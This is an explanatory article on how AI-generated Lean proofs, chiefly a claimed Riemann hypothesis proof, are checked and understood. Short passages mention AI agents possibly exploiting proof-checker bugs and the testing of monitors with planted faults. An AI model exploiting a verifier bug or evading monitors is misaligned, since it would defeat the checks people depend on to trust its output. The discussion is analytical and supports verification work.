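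Alpöge released 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, which prove the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered large parts of the argument and that nobody could explain it from end to end. Alpöge's announcement also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), he said three days later that the page count was a joke and that his code was full of rubbish but compiled.

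The release came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and some critics found the timing convenient. With an ordinary announcement, readers might reasonably have asked how far to trust a company's employee. Here they could run the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and gives the results of four checks. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

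### Buzzard's four questions

The checks followed a list that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had posted on his blog, Xena, eight days before the release. OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explained what people need to establish before trusting such code.

| Question | What can go wrong | What people did for the Riemann proof |
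|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | A small slip changes the theorem | Used Mathlib's existing statement, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | The code contains errors, or few people have a machine that can run it | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It proves something else, or redefines a term | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
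| Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker? | A false proof passes | Several independently written checkers examined it |

Compiling a very long proof can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his own machine quickly ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the third question, volunteers wrote a short file that contains the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. The comparison programs could then confirm that nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines had changed the meaning of the theorem.

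In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every step. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers fixed the kernel an hour after they received a report. A second checker is still good protection, since a false proof has to exploit a different bug in each, but people need current versions of both.

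Lean now also comes with verified proof checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it cannot accept a proof of a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude also wrote the Riemann proof being checked, but nobody has to rely on Claude's word that con-leche is sound, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause errors, so there is a second version in another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

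### The question that needs a reader

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three questions. The first needs a person, because a program can compare two formal statements but cannot check whether either expresses what mathematicians mean.

Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do little harm, since a sound checker would reject any proof of the statement. A slip that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a faulty definition gave the zeta function no zeros, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivially true, and every checker would rightly accept a proof of it.

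People had little to check for the Riemann hypothesis, and they didn't have to read the proof. Mathlib's statement says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. A number theorist who knows Lean can read that in a minute. She also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but experts had reviewed it before the proof existed, and volunteers read the definitions again in November.

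Other theorems need far more reading. In October the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no definition is so narrow that it leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and no proof would pass. But a proof could still pass if a definition were too broad, since that would only make the theorem weaker than it should be.

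Readers also need to compare the code with the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

The number of definitions that people have vetted grows slowly. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Mathlib had around 3,000 proposed additions open, more than 600 of them awaiting review, and would not accept reviews by AI. Certification reduces how much people have to read but can't eliminate it, and the people qualified to do that reading already have a backlog.

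### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Once a theorem has a formal statement, people can safely let an AI system rewrite its proof, because a simplification that breaks the logic will fail the check. Volunteers tried to shorten the Riemann proof first. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of it and the rest builds the mathematical tools the argument needs. Automatically removing unused code would have cut at most about 8 per cent, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

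On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a shorter version of the proof that he had made with colleagues and Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes their method. They replaced each definition with its full content, which turned the proof into a single long argument. They then looked for shortcuts that the boundaries between files had hidden, and divided the argument into separate parts again. Some sections needed new arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine with Mathlib already installed.

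Sernau also posted a readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with documentation and a guide. It is four times as long as the compact edition because the shortest code is rarely the easiest to follow. Six checkers accepted the compact edition. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who tracks the checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it proves the same five theorems as the original, so nobody had to examine the statements again.

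Claude wrote all the new code and documentation. As of 26 November, no mathematician had read the whole proof, and there was still no paper. Jay suggests that a written version might now take fewer than 1,300 pages, but he scaled that figure down from the 250,000 pages that Alpöge had called a joke, so the estimate has little value.

People do know how the argument is organised. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated guide with links to the code, divides it into fourteen components and three main steps:

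1. For numbers x in certain ranges, as far out as one likes, a combination of sums over primes stays below x^(½+9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes.
2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, those sums would have to rise higher than that.
3. The zeros that matter come in mirror pairs on either side of the line where the real part is ½. With none to the right, there can be none to the left.

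Steps 2 and 3 use well-understood mathematics, and nearly all the difficulty is in step 1. Rubinstein's own 265-page working guide, written with the help of three AI tools, shows how the hypothesis follows from a bound of this kind. The guide reduces the bound to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. A specialist can therefore follow why the bound would imply the hypothesis, but not yet why the bound is true.

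The certificate covers only the Lean code, not a guide that explains it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an earlier OpenAI result about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and showed that its Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof published with it. An AI-written explanation of a correct proof can likewise be wrong, and a reader who finds it convincing may have understood an argument that nobody has checked. The illustrated guide links each claim to the lines of code behind it, so a reader can check the explanation against the proof.

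### A human draft and its AI-assisted readers

Mathematicians also received a readable argument on 20 November, when Ravi Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis. Masullo had used no AI. Brian Conrad, whose judgement Vakil trusts greatly, had been examining the proof for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text before announcing it.

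Torres reports that about eight hours later Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found with the help of different AI models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself considers the draft far from ready.

The episode is a good example of AI assistants helping people check reasoning too long to read quickly. But it would be unfair to conclude that the models did in eight hours what Conrad had failed to do in months. Conrad had given extensive feedback, which Masullo was still working into the text, and may already have known about some of the problems.

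The two releases also required different kinds of trust. Frank Calegari, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage, objected in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that Vakil seemed in his post to lend the draft his authority as president of the American Mathematical Society. Alpöge's reputation may have made people quicker to run his code, but it had no effect on the result.

### Fermat and Yang–Mills

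A certificate adds much less when people already understand the argument. In September Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Wiles had presented an earlier version in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Anthropic hopes that formal proofs will reduce the work of this kind of checking, but does not think they should replace explanations written for people.

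Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, told readers that the new proof adds nothing to the mathematics. The Next Web reports that he was already 99.9 per cent sure Wiles's proof was right. He was much more impressed by the speed, because if AI can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days, it can start checking new research as people write it. His grant also requires him to produce a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write it for him.

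Experts played a larger part in the case of Yang–Mills theory. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that the pure quantum version of this theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, whether the theory's particles must have at least a certain mass, was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also found that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit.

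That complaint would never have come from a proof checker, because a reader has to know what a proof's ideas are to recognise whose they are. Experts are also needed more here because the statement is less familiar. Mathematicians had agreed for over a century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but someone has to judge whether a formal definition of a quantum theory matches what physicists mean by one.

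| Case | Confirmed by a proof checker? | How far people understood it by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | The outline, but not the main bound |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Yes | Fully, since the 1990s |
| Yang–Mills existence | Yes | Well enough for five experts to accept it and trace its sources |
| Masullo's draft | No | Well enough for readers to find problems |

### What mathematicians miss

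In *After Math* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proofs, which a machine could check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use again. A proof used to be both, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. AI can now produce logical proofs that aren't intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real solution needs both qualities. They say intelligibility alone isn't enough either, because a brilliant idea with an incomplete proof can hold a field back when nobody knows whether to build on it.

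Much of the value of a famous problem lies in the methods people invent to solve it. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point about the Navier–Stokes equations on the social network Mastodon. He explained that engineers and weather forecasters already know how well their calculations work, so settling the theoretical question would change little for them. Tao (2026) feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances, and five days later OpenAI announced such a solution.

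Some reuse of the Riemann hypothesis result began almost at once. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis, and their authors can now drop that assumption without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Maier describes volunteers combining the Lean proof with an existing one to obtain Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors. They needed only the theorem, since mathematicians already knew that the inequality was equivalent to the hypothesis.

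Extending the method is harder, but on 29 November Axiom Math (2026) extended Alpöge and Claude's approach to a wider family of functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The new proof relies on three published results that Axiom did not re-prove, and the Lean check covers only the reasoning from those results to the conclusion. The extension took nine days, so a method can evidently become useful before most mathematicians understand it. This answers part of Tao's concern, but if AI companies do most of this work, other people may fall further behind.

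People also need understanding to decide which proofs deserve their attention, and that choice matters more now that hundreds of AI papers arrive at once.

Software engineers often need to understand a proof less than mathematicians do. Adam Langley argues in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that, in theory, once a statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant and "only its existence matters". He makes practical exceptions, such as when a proof needs repair because the code has changed. His view suits a program whose users want to know that it won't crash, since they are just as safe if nobody learns anything from the proof. Whether a verified result is enough therefore depends on what people want from it, and mathematicians usually want to know why it is true.

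### Whether understanding can come later

Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow and intends to write the proof up properly. Calegari looks forward to learning about it as mathematicians come to understand it together, and tells his students that understanding is the goal. It need not matter much whether verification or understanding comes first. People can study a proof known to be correct with more confidence than a doubtful one, because they won't spend months on an obscure step that turns out to be wrong.

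People have also digested some AI-assisted results better than others, which suggests that digestion is possible. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranked three such results, all from 20 November, by how well people had digested them. The first, about a simpler model of fluids, had a human-readable proof. The paper for the second, about the Navier–Stokes equations, had a clear strategy but needed rewriting. The Riemann proof came last. Tao expected digesting it to take some time, though there was at least a human author to ask.

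The sceptical reply concerns incentives. Chu (2026), in *We are materially and tactically in a bad position*, points out that mathematics has no established way to reward people for digesting other people's proofs, let alone those of AI companies. Lance Fortnow observes in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write an explanation. Someone who already has the credit has less reason to finish that explanation. The Riemann proof is so famous that it will attract readers anyway, but the rest of OpenAI's October papers are much less certain to find any.

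Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a new field devoted to interpreting science made by machines. Judging by the work on the Riemann proof, its researchers might take a machine's argument, map its structure, shorten it, test whether the explanation matches the checked version, and identify ideas that could be used elsewhere. Tao's "Math 2.0", which he mentions in *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), has the similar aim of using AI to increase people's understanding instead of replacing it.

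Such a field would need a way to test its success, since a fluent AI-written guide can make readers feel they understand more than they do. Bodkin and colleagues propose that staff in AI research explain the work to auditors without AI help, an approach that would suit mathematics well. A number theorist who had no part in the proof could explain step 1 at a blackboard. Colleagues could then ask her which other functions the method should work for and where it should fail, and compare her predictions with what Lean later confirms.

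### Advice, policy and research plans

Little of this success carries over directly to questions that have no formal statement. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to raise the retirement age, and the system recommends 69. Given assumptions about births, wages and life expectancy, a program can formally confirm that the pension fund stays solvent until 2070. This resembles Axiom's extension, where Lean checked only the reasoning from three results to the conclusion. But those results have published proofs, whereas the government's assumptions are forecasts. Calculation also cannot settle whether the change would be fair to people in physically demanding jobs.

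One practice that does transfer is for people to separate what they want to establish from the argument for it, and spend their limited reading time on the first. Officials who agree in advance on what a good pension policy must achieve will be less likely to accept a polished answer to a different question. They will still have no equivalent of Mathlib's statement, because reasonable people disagree about what the policy should achieve and raise new objections once they see its effects.

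Explanations also matter more in advice than in mathematics. The Riemann proof still had a certificate even without a readable paper. But if an adviser recommends raising the retirement age and the overseer can't follow the reasoning, she loses most of her evidence as well as her understanding. She can rely only on the adviser's record, and there may be no relevant record for a policy with effects over forty years.

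Research plans can be only partly verified. A laboratory can test whether a monitor catches 95 per cent of planted faults, and can even prove that the counting program is correct. But it can't prove that the planted faults resemble those a dangerous model would commit, and the value of the experiment depends on that resemblance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including parts of the work of building better AI. A system's mathematics can look flawless because a checker removes its mistakes. If the system writes 1,000 attempted proofs and only one is right, the checker rejects the other 999 and the public sees a perfect record. People may then be tempted to trust the system's advice on subjects such as policy, where no checker removes the bad papers.
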